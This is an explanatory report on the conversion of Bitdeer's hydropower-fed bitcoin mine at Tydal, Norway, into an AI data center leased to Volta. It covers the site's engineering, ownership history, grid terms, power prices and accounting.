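# Norway's Tydal campus and the conversion of Nordic bitcoin-mining sites to AI data centers

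## What a bitcoin mine and an AI data center have in common

Tydal is a municipality in central Norway, close to the Swedish border, where the Singapore company Bitdeer has run a large bitcoin mine on hydropower. Bitdeer is now converting the mine into an AI data center, which houses processors for training and running AI models. Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026) described the work in October 2026, when it was still under way. The design allows for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of AI computing systems, and Anthropic will reportedly use them.

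Bitdeer mines bitcoin, designs its own mining machines and rents out computing for AI. It holds the site through a Norwegian subsidiary, Tydal Data Center AS. Volta, a computing company that started up in 2026, has a 16-year lease on most of the site. Nvidia designs the processors that Volta will install and has also invested in Volta. Dell, the American computer maker, is the technology provider. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is to buy the computing from Volta.

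That last link comes from Bloomberg's reporting. TheEnergyMag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*, which sets out the whole chain, found no public confirmation from Anthropic or Volta. Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) quoted Tydal Data Center as referring only to a "leading American AI laboratory" (translated from Norwegian). A day later, Fossen's *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal* (2026) called Anthropic the probable customer.

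### Rigs and clusters

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bookkeeper. Computers around the world compete to add the next batch of payments to the shared record. Each one combines the batch with an arbitrary number, runs the result through a fixed scrambling formula (a hash function) and checks whether the output falls below a threshold. If not, it tries another number. The first to succeed earns new bitcoins and fees. Nobody knows a shortcut, so over time a miner's share of the rewards matches its share of all guesses made worldwide. A mining rig is a machine whose chips can only make these guesses.

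The guesses take a lot of electricity. Bitdeer (2026) reported that its rigs used an average of 15.8 joules per trillion guesses in the second quarter of 2026. At that efficiency, making a quintillion guesses a second takes about 16 megawatts (MW), and the rigs in Bitdeer's own data centers were making 73 quintillion a second.

A GPU is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, and a GPU cluster is thousands of GPUs working on the same job. To train an AI model, each GPU works through its portion of the data or of the model, exchanges results with the others, and waits for the combined answer before the next step. A training run can repeat this for weeks. Clusters also do inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, where a delay of seconds matters. Most of the differences between the two kinds of site arise because a mining rig can drop out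 without affecting its neighbors, while losing a GPU during a training run disrupts the others.

Bitcoin-mining rigs and AI servers both run around the clock, turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and lose value quickly whether or not they are running. Bitdeer writes off its rigs over three years. Machines used for mining or for training AI models also don't have to be near a city. In *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, an article for the data center standards body Uptime Institute, Smolaks (2025) says miners could enter the AI business partly because they had chosen their sites for cheap and plentiful power rather than for nearness to customers or network hubs.

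Cheap power matters much more to the miner, though. Smolaks puts power at almost all of a mine's operating cost. Electricity made up about 93 percent of the cost of Bitdeer's own mining in the second quarter of 2026, excluding depreciation and share-based pay. Bitdeer paid an average of $44 per megawatt-hour, at which one megawatt running all year costs about $385,000. That is in the same range as the cost of building a megawatt of mining capacity, but only 3 to 6 percent of the cost of building a megawatt of AI data center, excluding GPUs. An AI operator can therefore outbid a miner for power, but needs it without interruption.

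### Where the requirements part

A miner who switches off a hall loses little beyond the income for those hours, because the rigs have no work in progress. Many miners profit from this flexibility by signing flexible power contracts, reselling electricity when prices rise and taking payment for shutting down when the grid is short of power. *From Bitcoin to AI* (Bajarin, 2025), which draws mostly on American sites, reports that such deals have in some cases cut the net cost of power to a few cents per kilowatt-hour.

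In a GPU cluster, one dip in voltage can crash a training run across thousands of processors. Operators save the state of a run at intervals, so they seldom lose all of it, but the whole cluster earns nothing while they restart. Bajarin says AI customers expect 99.98 to 99.995 percent availability, which allows 26 to 105 minutes of downtime a year. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg sees this as an argument for putting a mine and an AI data center on one site, with the mine shutting down whenever the AI load peaks.

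Mines and AI data centers also differ in backup power. According to Smolaks, many mines have no batteries, generators or fuel, and some keep their machines outdoors under little more than a roof. An AI data center has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries or similar equipment to take over the instant the grid fails, and generators that then take over from the UPS. Bajarin says operators often size the generators at 1.2 to 2 times the power of the computers. The cooling also needs protection, because dense racks overheat quickly once the coolant stops. At Ellendale, North Dakota, the mining operator Applied Digital designed its first AI building with two separate grid feeds, two spare units for most of the mechanical equipment, and 1.36 million liters of stored chilled water to maintain cooling during an outage.

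AI racks give off far more heat than mining racks. A typical mining rack gives off about 10 kilowatts, by Bajarin's figures, which fans can remove. Current AI racks run at 120 to 180 kilowatts. At Johor Bahru in Malaysia, Bitdeer plans to run 128 of Nvidia's GB300 racks, the generation before Vera Rubin, on 21.7 MW, or about 170 kilowatts each. Above 30 or 40 kilowatts, a rack needs liquid cooling, because a liter of water can carry off thousands of times as much heat as a liter of air. Pipes bring the coolant to metal plates on the chips. According to Smolaks, Nvidia plans to ship racks of more than 500 kilowatts by the end of 2027. Smolaks doubts that many of the data centers now being built could handle them.

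Tydal had liquid cooling before its conversion began, and Bitdeer makes water-cooled rigs as well as air-cooled ones. Bajarin calls the cooling of mines and AI data centers a complete mismatch, which is too strong for some mines.

Electrical distribution, networks and floors differ less dramatically, but each can hold up a project:

- **Voltage.** Rigs in American mines run at 208 to 240 volts. AI halls need 480 volts or more, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and so with thinner cables and smaller losses.
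- **Network links.** A rig receives a little data and sends back a little, so a modest internet connection will do. A GPU cluster needs very fast links between its racks, plus high-capacity fiber to the outside world, preferably by more than one route. In a cluster of 100,000 processors, Bajarin notes, even a tiny failure rate in the optical links means dozens of faults a day. A remote mine with ample power and no fiber may be useless for AI.
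- **Floor loading.** AI racks are heavier than mining racks, and the pipes and power rails above them add to the weight. Many mines are light-framed warehouses that would need reinforcement or rebuilding.

These differences make an AI data center much more expensive to build than a mine. Bajarin estimates that a simple air-cooled mine costs a few hundred thousand dollars per megawatt, a liquid-cooled AI data center $6 million to $8 million, and one with full redundancy $10 million to $13 million, before the cost of the computers. He puts the gap at roughly tenfold, but it seems larger from his own figures, since an AI data center at $6 million per megawatt costs twenty times as much as a mine at $300,000.

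### What a converted mine keeps

A miner's most valuable asset is permission to draw a large amount of power, with the equipment to do it already in place. Large substation transformers, which step electricity down from the transmission grid, take two to three years to arrive, according to Bajarin, and in important markets the wait from the first grid study to full power can be four years or more. A mine has already gone through these waits. It also has land with industrial zoning and, usually, a working relationship with the local utility. Ramboll, an engineering consultancy, similarly says that the power capacity carries over, while the redundancy of the power supply and the cooling need upgrading.

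Little of the equipment downstream of the substation can be reused. The operator has to remove the mining rigs, because their chips cannot run AI models, and usually the smaller transformers, switchgear, cabling and air cooling as well. It also has to add uninterruptible power supplies, batteries, generators and fiber. If the site depends on a single transmission line, a second one may take years to permit and build, regardless of who pays for it. Bajarin concludes that refitting a mining building for AI cooling is often nearly as expensive and complex as building from scratch.

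Whether a mining building can be reused for AI depends on the site, and Bitdeer does not plan to reuse the building at two of its American sites. At Wenatchee, in Washington State, the company has removed the mining data center and applied for a new building permit, so existing permits don't always carry over either. At Rockdale, Texas, it told investors in May 2026 that it planned to build the AI data center on adjacent land and keep the mine running.

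Tydal is a more favorable case. Bitdeer told investors in late 2025 that its Norwegian team had designed the site with AI in mind as the final use, with liquid cooling and sturdier electrical equipment than mines normally have. On Bitdeer's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) in February, chief strategy officer Haris Basit said the company had built Tydal to Tier 3 specifications, with independent 100 MW transformers. Tier 3 is an Uptime Institute grade for data centers whose staff can service any part of the power and cooling systems without switching off the computers. Basit also listed uninterruptible power supplies, batteries and backup generation among the things still to add. Tier 3 requires backup generation, so he was probably referring to the layout of the electrical and cooling systems.

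Bitdeer was looking for a tenant when it made these statements, so it had good reason to praise the site. A later remark makes the statements easier to believe. In Bitdeer's *BTDR Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Basit said that conversion in Norway needed far less capital than normal, but that analysts should expect costs closer to the usual level at the American sites. A company that only wanted to promote its mines probably wouldn't have volunteered that the American conversions would cost more.

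### Gross capacity, IT capacity and PUE

Two numbers describe the size of a data center, and announcements do not always say which one they give. Gross capacity is all the electrical power that a site or hall can draw, including what goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the equipment. IT capacity, or critical IT capacity, is the part that reaches the computers. The ratio between the two kinds of power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

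PUE = total facility power ÷ power used by the computers

A hypothetical site that draws 100 MW and delivers 80 MW to its computers has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25. If better cooling lowers the PUE to 1.1, the same grid connection can supply about 91 MW of computers (100 ÷ 1.1), giving the owner another 11 MW to rent out. A cold climate is worth money because it reduces the power needed for cooling. Bitdeer expects a PUE of about 1.1 at Tydal and credits the weather and chilled water from a nearby lake.

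Dividing a site's published electrical capacity by its published IT capacity does not always give the PUE that the operator reports. PUE is normally an annual average, while capacity figures must allow for the hottest day and for reserve equipment. Bitdeer also mixes the two measures, listing most of its sites by electrical capacity but Johor Bahru by IT capacity. It gives its lease with Volta as 121 MW of IT capacity, though it otherwise describes that campus by gross capacity.

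### Colocation and AI cloud

A miner with a suitable site can sell AI capacity in two ways. In colocation, it rents out powered and cooled space, and the tenant brings the computers. In an AI cloud, it buys or otherwise controls the GPUs and rents out time on them.

A colocation landlord has to finish the building on schedule, keep the power and cooling running, and rely on the tenant being able to pay for a decade or more. This is why Basit put sound credit first, either the tenant's own or a guarantor's, when asked in May what kind of tenant Bitdeer wanted for Tydal. The landlord also runs the risk that later generations of racks will outgrow the halls. The tenant bears the risk that the GPUs will be worth little in three years or that no one will want to rent them.

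In an AI cloud, the provider takes on those last risks and keeps the gains. Between late 2025 and May 2026, Bitdeer raised the hourly price of its H100s, a GPU model from 2022, by about 40 percent, and the share of its GPUs in use rose from 41 percent in January to 94 percent in March. But its AI cloud still cost more to run in the second quarter than the $14 million it brought in. The risks are clearer at Applied Digital, which has had both businesses. In one quarter of its 2026 financial year, rent from its 100 MW AI building drove up revenue while the company wrote down its cloud business by $59.7 million, according to AllMind's *Applied Digital (APLD) Q3 2026 Earnings Transcript*.

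Bitdeer's policy is colocation for large sites and AI cloud for small ones, where it can buy GPUs a few thousand at a time against signed contracts. It has kept both options open for the two halls at Tydal that Volta has not leased. The leased part combines the two models. Bitdeer is the colocation landlord and will own none of the AI computers. Volta rents the space, installs the GPUs and sells computing as an AI cloud, so Volta bears the risk of what they will earn after its reported contract with Anthropic ends.

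## How Tydal became a bitcoin mine, up to 2025

Tydal is a small municipality in the southeast of Trøndelag, the county around the city of Trondheim. The data center is at Kirkvollen, about 200 meters from Nea, a substation on the regional grid. The municipal council zoned Kirkvollen for industry in June 2018, almost three years before the data center company existed. When Tydal Data Center (2024) applied for a license to build the electrical equipment for an expansion, it said that being close to the substation was a main reason for the location. The company described the area as important for local outings and mentioned no earlier industry on the plot.

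### Why miners came to Norway's hydropower districts

Norway gets most of its electricity from hydropower, and many of the plants are in thinly populated valleys. The Nordic electricity market is divided into areas, each with its own wholesale price. When an area produces more power than it uses and the power lines cannot carry all of the surplus away, its price falls below that of the areas with the big cities. Bitcoin miners, unlike most businesses, can move to where the surplus is.

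A directory entry for another mine in Trøndelag, Data Center Map's *Bitzero Namsskogan*, lists the usual attractions of low regional prices, cool air, hydropower and nearby network lines. Namsskogan is in a different price area from Tydal, so the entry is evidence of what miners were looking for but not of what power cost in Tydal. The Tydal company made a similar pitch in 2021, while the site was still under construction. It advertised a connection to a grid of nearly 500 MW supplied by local hydropower plants and wind farms, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Acquires Its Bitcoin Mining Landlords in Norway for $30M+* (2024). The company's first data center could use less than a tenth of that capacity.

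Rural municipalities wanted employers. Near Mo i Rana, farther north, the bitcoin-mining company Bitfury promised about 30 jobs with a $35 million data center, as CoinGeek's *Bitfury secures government nod 35m data center Norway* reported. In the foreword to the government's data center strategy, Regjeringen's *Norske datasenter*, the minister for rural districts and digitalization also presented data centers as a source of jobs throughout the country. But the minister's examples of what data centers would do for Norway were in welfare services and fish farming, which bitcoin mines do not support.

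The company described Tydal's municipal government as "very positive" (translated from Norwegian), and the municipality gave building permits for both the first data center and the expansion. The project did bring jobs, but few for the amount of power. Company register data in *Tydal Data Center AS* (2025) show 30 employees in September 2025, up from 22 in a listing nine months earlier. By then the site had a license for 180 MW, or 6 MW per employee, not counting the staff of Bitdeer's other Norwegian companies.

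### From tenant to owner

Lars Naas and Haakon Bryhni founded Tydal Data Center AS in April 2021, according to Bitdeer (2026). A sister company, Troll Housing AS, had a similar site near Molde, on the west coast. Bitmain, a Chinese maker of mining rigs, had spun off Bitdeer in January 2021.

Bitdeer came to Tydal as a tenant, renting land and power capacity from the two Norwegian companies and running its rigs in containers. Baxtel's *BitDeer*, another directory entry, describes both mobile mining units and conventional buildings at Tydal and dates the site to 2022. That agrees with Tydal Data Center, which reported that the first 40 MW had been running since August 2022. Bitdeer's annual report for 2024 gave December 2019 as the start of its Norwegian mines, but it described Molde and Tydal together, and the date can only be right for Molde.

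The landlord did well at first. In 2023 it earned a profit of 49 million kroner on operating income of 306 million kroner (about $29 million), according to the older register listing, *Tydal Data Center AS* (2024). Bryhni held half the company.

On April 3, 2024, Bitdeer agreed to buy all the shares in both Norwegian companies from two holding companies, Bryhni's and Renol Invest AS. The sellers received $15 million in cash, a five-year, $15 million loan note at 6 percent interest, and 417,130 Bitdeer shares worth about $3.3 million. They also got an option to buy $15 million worth of Bitdeer shares at $35.96 each, about four and a half times the market price. Bitdeer repaid the loan note in full that December.

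TheEnergyMag noted at the time that it was unclear what power or infrastructure Bitdeer would gain. Tydal Data Center's license application partly clarifies this by showing that the company owned the land and had the power agreement with Tensio, the regional grid company. Bitdeer was already a tenant at Tydal and had begun a large expansion there. Buying its landlord gave it control of the land and the grid connection, without which it could hardly have later leased out the site for 16 years.

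The founders stayed on, and when Bitdeer's *Report under the Transparency Act* came out in June 2026, Bryhni still chaired Tydal Data Center and Naas chaired Troll Housing. According to the report, the two acquired companies build and maintain the sites for a third subsidiary, Norwegian AI Technology AS, which hosts the machines. A fourth, Bitdeer Norway AS, provides the computing power.

### The 175 MW expansion

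Bitdeer announced in July 2023 that it had started building another 175 MW of mining capacity at Tydal, according to Datacenter Forum's *Crypto company Bitdeer announces Norwegian data center construction* (2023). The expansion was due to be ready in 2025 and would more than quadruple the site's capacity.

According to the license application, Tydal Data Center was building two switchgear buildings, an administration building and six data halls with a combined floor area of 10,360 square meters. It would place 54 large transformers around the halls to reduce the voltage to 415 volts. It estimated the total cost at about 247 million kroner (roughly $23 million), including 51.5 million kroner for the halls, 45 million for the high-voltage switchgear and 34 million for the transformers.

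The company hoped to test the connection in September 2024 and begin operating before the end of that year, but it missed both dates. NVE (2025), the Norwegian energy directorate, granted the license on March 28, 2025. It saw no need for a public consultation because the equipment would stand on industrial land and have little effect on its surroundings. It is unclear how long NVE took to decide, because the application's cover is dated January 9, 2024, but NVE dates the application January 13, 2025. The text names Norwegian AI Technology as the owner, which it became only through the April 2024 purchase, so the company probably revised the text and left the old date on the cover.

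The work went quickly once the license came. Bitdeer planned to power up 70 MW in early April 2025 and the other 105 MW by the middle of the year. In May, Bitdeer (2025) reported that it had begun powering up the site, using mining rigs of its own design. On October 14, Bitdeer (2025) announced that all 175 MW had power, a few months later than planned. The halls were not yet full. Rigs that would draw about 90 MW were still on their way to Norway and to Bhutan, where Bitdeer had just completed a 500 MW mine.

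Bitdeer puts the site's capacity at 225 MW (50 MW in the first phase and 175 MW in the second), but the authorities' license covers 180 MW (40 MW plus 140 MW), the amount the grid companies had agreed to deliver. Bitdeer's figures may reflect the size of the transformers. The 20 in the first phase have a combined rating equivalent to about 50 MW, and the 54 in the second about 170 MW.

### Did Bitdeer design the new halls for AI?

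Bitdeer's management told investors in late 2025 that its Norwegian team had planned the new halls with AI as their final use. Evidence from the construction years only partly supports this.

Bitdeer's annual report for 2024 still listed the expansion as a mining data center as of the end of March 2025. Bitdeer had also hired a consultancy, TLM Group, to judge which of its sites would suit AI, but the review covered only sites in the United States. If Bitdeer already regarded Tydal as a future AI campus, it had not told its shareholders. It is also unclear from the license application whether the site was meant for AI. In it, Tydal Data Center called the site a "data storage center" (translated from Norwegian) and mentioned neither bitcoin nor AI, except in the name of its owner, Norwegian AI Technology. That name is little evidence of plans for AI, since the company hosted mining rigs.

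The budget looks like one for a bitcoin mine. It comes to about $165,000 per megawatt, less than the few hundred thousand dollars Bajarin gives for a simple air-cooled mine and a tiny fraction of the cost of an AI data center. It lists no uninterruptible power supplies, batteries or generators. The company drew it up to get a license for electrical equipment, so it may be incomplete, and it seems to omit the cooling plant too. But Basit, Bitdeer's strategy chief, said in 2026 that the company still had to add backup power, among other things. The grid agreement also suited a mine, because it allowed the grid company to cut off 80 of the 180 MW in certain situations.

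The cooling is better evidence for management's account. In April 2024 Bitdeer still planned to use immersion cooling, which submerges the rigs in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. By March 2025 it was describing a "hydro cooling" data center, which pipes water to the chips much as current AI racks do. That change made the halls easier to convert to AI. But Bitdeer also had a reason to make it for mining alone, because it had launched its own water-cooled rig in October 2024 and needed somewhere to run it. Most likely the designers were building a mine and allowed for later AI use.

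### The first AI plan

Bitdeer seems to have first named Tydal as an AI site on October 14, 2025, in the same update that announced it had completed the mining halls. Bitdeer (2025) said it would convert the new 175 MW phase into an AI data center by the fourth quarter of 2026. It promised 164 MW of IT capacity, a cost well below that of an average new AI data center in Norway or the United States, and minimal disruption to mining. The main project was in Clarington, Ohio, where Bitdeer expected 570 MW and had just let a preliminary agreement with a development partner lapse so it could play a larger role. Bitdeer's business chief, Matt Kong, said more and more companies were asking about its power.

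Two of the promises for Tydal, on IT capacity and mining, soon looked doubtful. An IT capacity of 164 MW would leave only 11 MW for cooling and losses, a smaller share than Bitdeer now expects to need. The lease it later signed with Volta is for 121 MW, although that excludes two halls. Bitdeer's update for May 2026 lists both phases, including the original 50 MW, as changing from "Crypto to Colocation", which leaves no part of Tydal for mining.

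In January 2026 Bitdeer's cloud subsidiary, Bitdeer AI (2026), already listed Tydal among the AI data centers that the group was "constructing". Bitdeer did not announce a contractor for the conversion until the end of March.

In the October 2025 update, Bitdeer also forecast that the company as a whole would have more than 200 MW of IT capacity for AI by the end of 2026, most of which would have had to come from Tydal. In "the most optimistic scenario", it would fill all 200 MW with its own GPUs and reach an annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of more than $2 billion.

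The hourly price per GPU behind this forecast was plausible. At the density Bitdeer plans for Johor Bahru, with 72 GPUs to a rack, 200 MW could run about 85,000 GPUs. They would earn $2 billion a year if each brought in about $2.70 an hour around the clock. Getting the GPUs was the harder part. Bitdeer had 584 in September 2025. By the end of 2024 it had paid about $13.2 million for 34 Nvidia servers, or nearly $50,000 per GPU if each server held eight. At that price, 85,000 GPUs would cost about $4 billion.

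With less than a month of 2026 left, the optimistic scenario is out of reach. Bitdeer's AI cloud grew quickly, from an annualized $8 million in September 2025 to $76 million in June 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer’s Bitcoin Output Climbs to 990 as AI Cloud Run Rate Reaches $76M*. But that was less than 4 percent of $2 billion, and it came from only 4,248 GPUs. Bitdeer's cash at the end of June, $496 million, would have paid for about an eighth of the GPUs the scenario required. In August, TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Secures $400M Malaysia AI Contract, Targets 350 MW by 2028* reported a new target two years later than the old one. By then, Bitdeer had leased most of Tydal to Volta and could no longer use that part for its own AI cloud.

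## Tydal's power supply and grid connection

The state-owned company Statkraft runs two hydropower plants, Nea and Tya, in a shared cavern inside a mountain in Tydal municipality. NVE (2026) described the plants in a decision on Statkraft's plans to upgrade them. At Nea, which opened in 1960, water drops 375 meters from the lake Vessingsjøen to three turbines with a combined capacity of 180 MW. Tya opened in 1964 and has a single 43 MW turbine. In an average year, Nea produces 726 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity and Tya produces 189.

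The data center's grid license also happens to be for 180 MW, but Nea could not supply that much by itself. Operators of reservoir plants save water for the hours when power is expensive, while a data center runs day and night. Nea and Tya together average about 104 MW over the year, less than the 133 MW that the four halls Volta has leased can draw.

Actual consumption will be somewhat lower. In *Svar på spørsmål nr. 2086* (2025), a written reply to the Norwegian parliament, energy minister Terje Aasland assumed that data centers use 80 percent of their capacity on average. At that rate, the leased halls would use about 930 GWh a year and the whole site about 1,260 GWh. The two nearby hydropower plants produce slightly less than the leased halls alone would use, so Tydal still needs power from the rest of the grid.

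### From the reservoirs to the data halls

Most of the stored water is in Nesjøen, a reservoir whose level can vary by 23 meters. The Tya plant's intake lake, Sellisjøen, holds only enough water to run the plant for 12 or 13 hours.

Statkraft plans to replace the turbines and generators and to repair or replace the outlet tunnel, which several rockfalls have made unstable. The work would add 14 MW of capacity but only about 22 GWh of annual production, raising the plants' average output to 107 MW. Statkraft must draw down both intake lakes while it works on the intakes, so local production will probably drop for a time. NVE decided in March 2026 that the upgrade did not need a new license. It is separately reviewing the terms on which Statkraft regulates the river, at the request of the county and the municipalities of Tydal and neighboring Selbu. Such a review can lead to stricter limits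 on water levels and flows, which would give Statkraft less freedom to choose when to generate power.

The data center draws its electricity from the Nea substation, like any other large customer, rather than through a private line from the power plants. High-voltage lines connect Nea to Klæbu, near Trondheim, in the west and to Järpströmmen, in Sweden, in the east. Statnett, another state-owned company, runs the national transmission grid. Tensio runs the regional grid and the part of the substation that serves the data center.

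Tydal Data Center described in its license application how electricity reaches the computers. Tensio's transformers reduce the voltage from 132 kilovolts (kV) to 22 kV. Eight sets of underground cable carry the power to two switchgear buildings on the site, and transformers around the halls lower the voltage to 415 volts for the halls. Tydal Data Center's responsibility begins at Tensio's 22 kV switchgear, but it agreed to pay the full cost of the connection.

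The eight sets of cables can carry 30 MW each, or 240 MW in all, so the site could lose two sets and still receive 180 MW. The transformers have less spare capacity. NVE's 2025 license decision mentions two new transformers for the data center, probably the "independent 100 MW transformers" that Basit, Bitdeer's strategy chief, described to investors. If one failed, the other could supply only about three-quarters of what the leased halls can draw. Such failures are rare, but a replacement can take years to arrive.

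### Firm and interruptible power

A customer with a firm connection can draw the agreed power at any time, except when something breaks. Norwegian rules also allow a connection with conditions, under which the grid company may disconnect the customer or limit its consumption in agreed situations. The grid company can then connect the customer sooner, because it doesn't first have to build enough spare capacity for every fault.

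According to NVE, Tensio confirmed that it could safely supply Tydal with 180 MW once it had completed certain work on its own grid. Until then, the whole connection would be interruptible. Afterward, 100 MW would be firm and 80 MW would remain interruptible, under an agreement that Tydal Data Center entered into voluntarily. Bitdeer powered up the last of the mining halls in October 2025, so the new transformers were presumably working by then, but this does not prove that Tensio had finished all the work and made the 100 MW firm.

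These terms suited a mine better than they suit Volta. Even if Bitdeer switched off the two halls that Volta has not leased, the other four could draw 33 MW more than the firm 100 MW. That 100 MW is enough for about 91 MW of computers, but the lease is for 121 MW. Unless Bitdeer has negotiated new terms since 2025, about a quarter of the leased capacity depends on power that Tensio may cut off.

How much this matters depends on how often Tensio would use its right to reduce or interrupt the supply. The application describes the circumstances only as "certain defined cases" (translated from Norwegian). Typical cases on other grids are the loss of an important line, or maintenance that leaves no spare line in service, and at a well-connected substation these may total a few hours a year or none. But AI customers expect so little downtime that one two-hour disconnection would exceed the year's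 allowance. The site therefore needs backup power for deliberate disconnections as well as accidental outages. Bitdeer could keep the computers running on generators, since Tensio only needs the load off its grid.

Changing from bitcoin to AI does not in itself give the site better or worse terms. Craig (2026), writing for the energy news service Argus, quoted the Norwegian government as saying it "does not classify specific sectors as firm or interruptible load", and reported that it had no plans to change this. Statnett told Craig that it had to treat all sectors equally. The rules could still change. The energy ministry has consulted on refunding grid contributions after decisions to give some customers priority (Regjeringen, *Endringer i forskrift for omsetningskonsesjonærer*).

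The license for the site's electrical equipment, NVE's *Anleggskonsesjon* (2025), is valid until March 2055, about 12 years after Volta's lease is due to end. NVE can add conditions if strong public interests require it. It can also withdraw the license if the owner, a subsidiary of Volta's landlord, goes bankrupt or begins debt negotiations, so Volta's supply depends partly on the subsidiary's finances.

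### Is it one of Europe's most reliable connections?

On Bitdeer's second-quarter earnings call, Basit said Tydal had "one of the highest reliability grid connections in Europe" (Bitdeer, 2026), but gave no outage figures with the claim. Checking it would require the number and length of interruptions at Nea over several years, and the same figures for other European sites.

The grid layout gives the claim some support. The data center is next to a major substation, with lines in two directions and hydropower close by. Its cables are only 200 meters long and run underground, where falling trees can't damage them. Tydal is much better placed than the many customers in rural Norway who are at the end of a long overhead line.

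But weather can still affect the lines that feed the substation. According to Tensio's *Års- og bærekraftrapport 2025* (2026), three severe storms struck Trøndelag in 2025. The resulting power cuts exposed weaknesses in critical infrastructure and left the company with very high outage costs, because a grid company's permitted revenue falls when its customers lose power. These costs covered the whole region, and many of the cuts may have been on small local lines that don't supply the data center. Even so, the outages are a reason not to infer one substation's reliability from Norway's general reputation.

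Statnett's *Årsrapport fra systemansvarlig* covers major disturbances and reliability indicators for the national grid, and *Driften av kraftsystemet 2025* (2026), from RME, the energy regulator within NVE, draws on it. These indicators describe the national system, but a tenant at Tydal needs to know about the site's own substation and grid agreement. The agreement is the weaker point. It lets the grid company cut off 80 of the connection's 180 MW, and even if that seldom happens, it is hard to call the connection one of Europe's most reliable.

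### Why power is cheap in central Norway

Norway has five electricity price areas, and Tydal is in the central one, NO3, which includes Trondheim. Every day, producers and buyers submit bids for each short interval of the following day, and a joint European auction sets a price for every area. Two neighboring areas get the same price unless the lines between them are full.

Suppose that producers in an area offer 3,000 MW at a low price, local customers want 2,000 MW and the lines can export 600 MW. The remaining 400 MW has no buyer. The price falls until enough producers choose to keep their water in the reservoirs, or until local customers use more power.

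NVE's *Status og utvikling i kraftsystemet 2025-2030* (2026) reported record Norwegian electricity production of 161 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and a record surplus of 23 TWh, compared with about 15 TWh in an average year. Reservoirs in central and northern Norway were well filled, but grid bottlenecks prevented the differences between regions from evening out, and the price gaps were large. Tydal was in a low-price area. Southern Norway has undersea cables to Germany and other countries, so its prices follow theirs more closely. Gas and coal plants often set the German price because they are the most expensive plants needed in a given hour.

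Running the leased halls at their full 133 MW for a year would take about 1.17 million megawatt-hours, so each $10 increase in the price per megawatt-hour would add nearly $12 million to the annual bill. Volta will bear that cost because it reimburses Bitdeer for electricity.

Tydal's price advantage may not last for the whole lease. In 2025 Statnett opened a line that completed a continuous 420 kV grid from northern to southern Norway (Statnett, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Statnett also plans to invest twice as much in the decade to 2035 as in the previous decade. Stronger lines let more surplus power flow out of the cheap areas, which raises prices there and lowers them elsewhere. New data centers and factories in central Norway would also use up some of the surplus.

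The boundaries of the price areas can also change. Statnett (2026) considers the single price for northern Norway too imprecise a signal to producers and consumers, and is studying whether to divide the area in two. The division under study does not include Tydal, but Tydal's electricity price also depends on where Statnett sets the boundaries.

### Winter, dry years and Bitdeer's results

Water costs a hydropower producer nothing, but a reservoir holds a limited amount, and water released today cannot be used to generate power next month. Statkraft therefore compares today's power price with the price it expects later, and holds water back if the later price looks better. The expected future price thus affects the price of hydropower even on days when the reservoirs are full enough.

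Norwegians heat most of their homes with electricity, so demand peaks in winter, when precipitation in the mountains falls as snow and does not reach the turbines until it melts. Producers draw the reservoirs down through the winter, and Nesjøen usually begins to refill around the start of May. Statkraft expects to move some production from the second half of April to the weeks before after the upgrade, which would leave the lake up to a meter lower in late winter. Saanti sijte, a reindeer-herding district, told NVE that this could crack the ice just as the herds cross to their summer pastures.

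In a dry year, less water flows into the reservoirs and producers conserve what they have stored. Prices rise, and an area that normally exports power may have to import it at its neighbors' prices. In the driest years, the upgraded plants would also leave Nesjøen's water level slightly lower through the summer. A site that was cheap to run in 2025, when reservoirs in central Norway were high, could be considerably more expensive after a dry autumn and a cold winter.

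Bitdeer's accounts show signs of these swings. On its call for the first quarter of 2026, the company advertised Tydal's "stable baseload power" but also attributed a gross loss of $39 million to seasonal power costs in Norway and Bhutan, the low price of bitcoin, and depreciation of its mining rigs. Management expected electricity to become cheaper in spring and summer.

The two statements are compatible, since the first is about supply and the second about cost. A hydropower system with large reservoirs can deliver the same amount of power every hour while the price doubles. Steady delivery matters more to an AI tenant than a steady price, but an investor who took "stable" to mean a predictable power bill would have been misled.

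It is also unclear how much of the problem arose in Norway. Bitdeer had about 264 MW of capacity there and 600 MW in Bhutan, where rivers run low in winter, so Bhutan may have had the larger effect. Bitdeer also blamed seasonal factors in the two countries for a "modest decline" in its bitcoin production from 705 in February to 661 in March. Daily production fell more sharply, by about 15 percent, because March is three days longer. Bitdeer did not say whether the rigs had stood idle because power was too expensive or too scarce. It had also begun removing rigs at Tydal by its call in May.

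Bitdeer reported a second-quarter gain of $13.0 million on the fair value of its "power purchase arrangements in Norway". A power purchase agreement is a contract to buy electricity over a period, often at a fixed price. If a company has agreed to pay $40 per megawatt-hour and the expected market price is $50, the contract is worth $10 for every megawatt-hour still to be delivered. The company records that value as a gain before it receives the power.

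At the end of June, Bitdeer had $19.5 million in derivative assets and $6.5 million in derivative liabilities on its balance sheet. The difference, $13.0 million, equals the gain. Bitdeer had recorded no derivative assets or liabilities at the end of 2025, so the whole value of the contracts entered the accounts in one quarter. Most of the assets were current, so they mainly covered power for the next 12 months rather than the full 16-year lease.

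The simplest explanation is that Bitdeer signed contracts in the spring and expected Norwegian prices then rose. Another is that the contracts were older. American accounting rules usually let a company leave an ordinary power contract off its balance sheet if it intends to use the power itself, but Bitdeer was shutting down its rigs at Tydal and may have had to start valuing power that it might now sell back to the market. In either case, the gain shows that Bitdeer had fixed at least some of its Norwegian power prices and that the market price had moved enough to matter. The $13.0 million gain was nearly an eighth of what Bitdeer spent on electricity for mining that quarter.

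### What "100 percent renewable" means

Bitdeer describes Tydal as entirely powered by renewable energy. This is close to true of the physical supply, since nearly all Norwegian electricity comes from hydropower and wind, and the plants nearest the site are hydroelectric. But nobody can direct a particular plant's output to a particular user, so when central Norway imports electricity, some of Tydal's supply comes from the Swedish system, which also has nuclear power.

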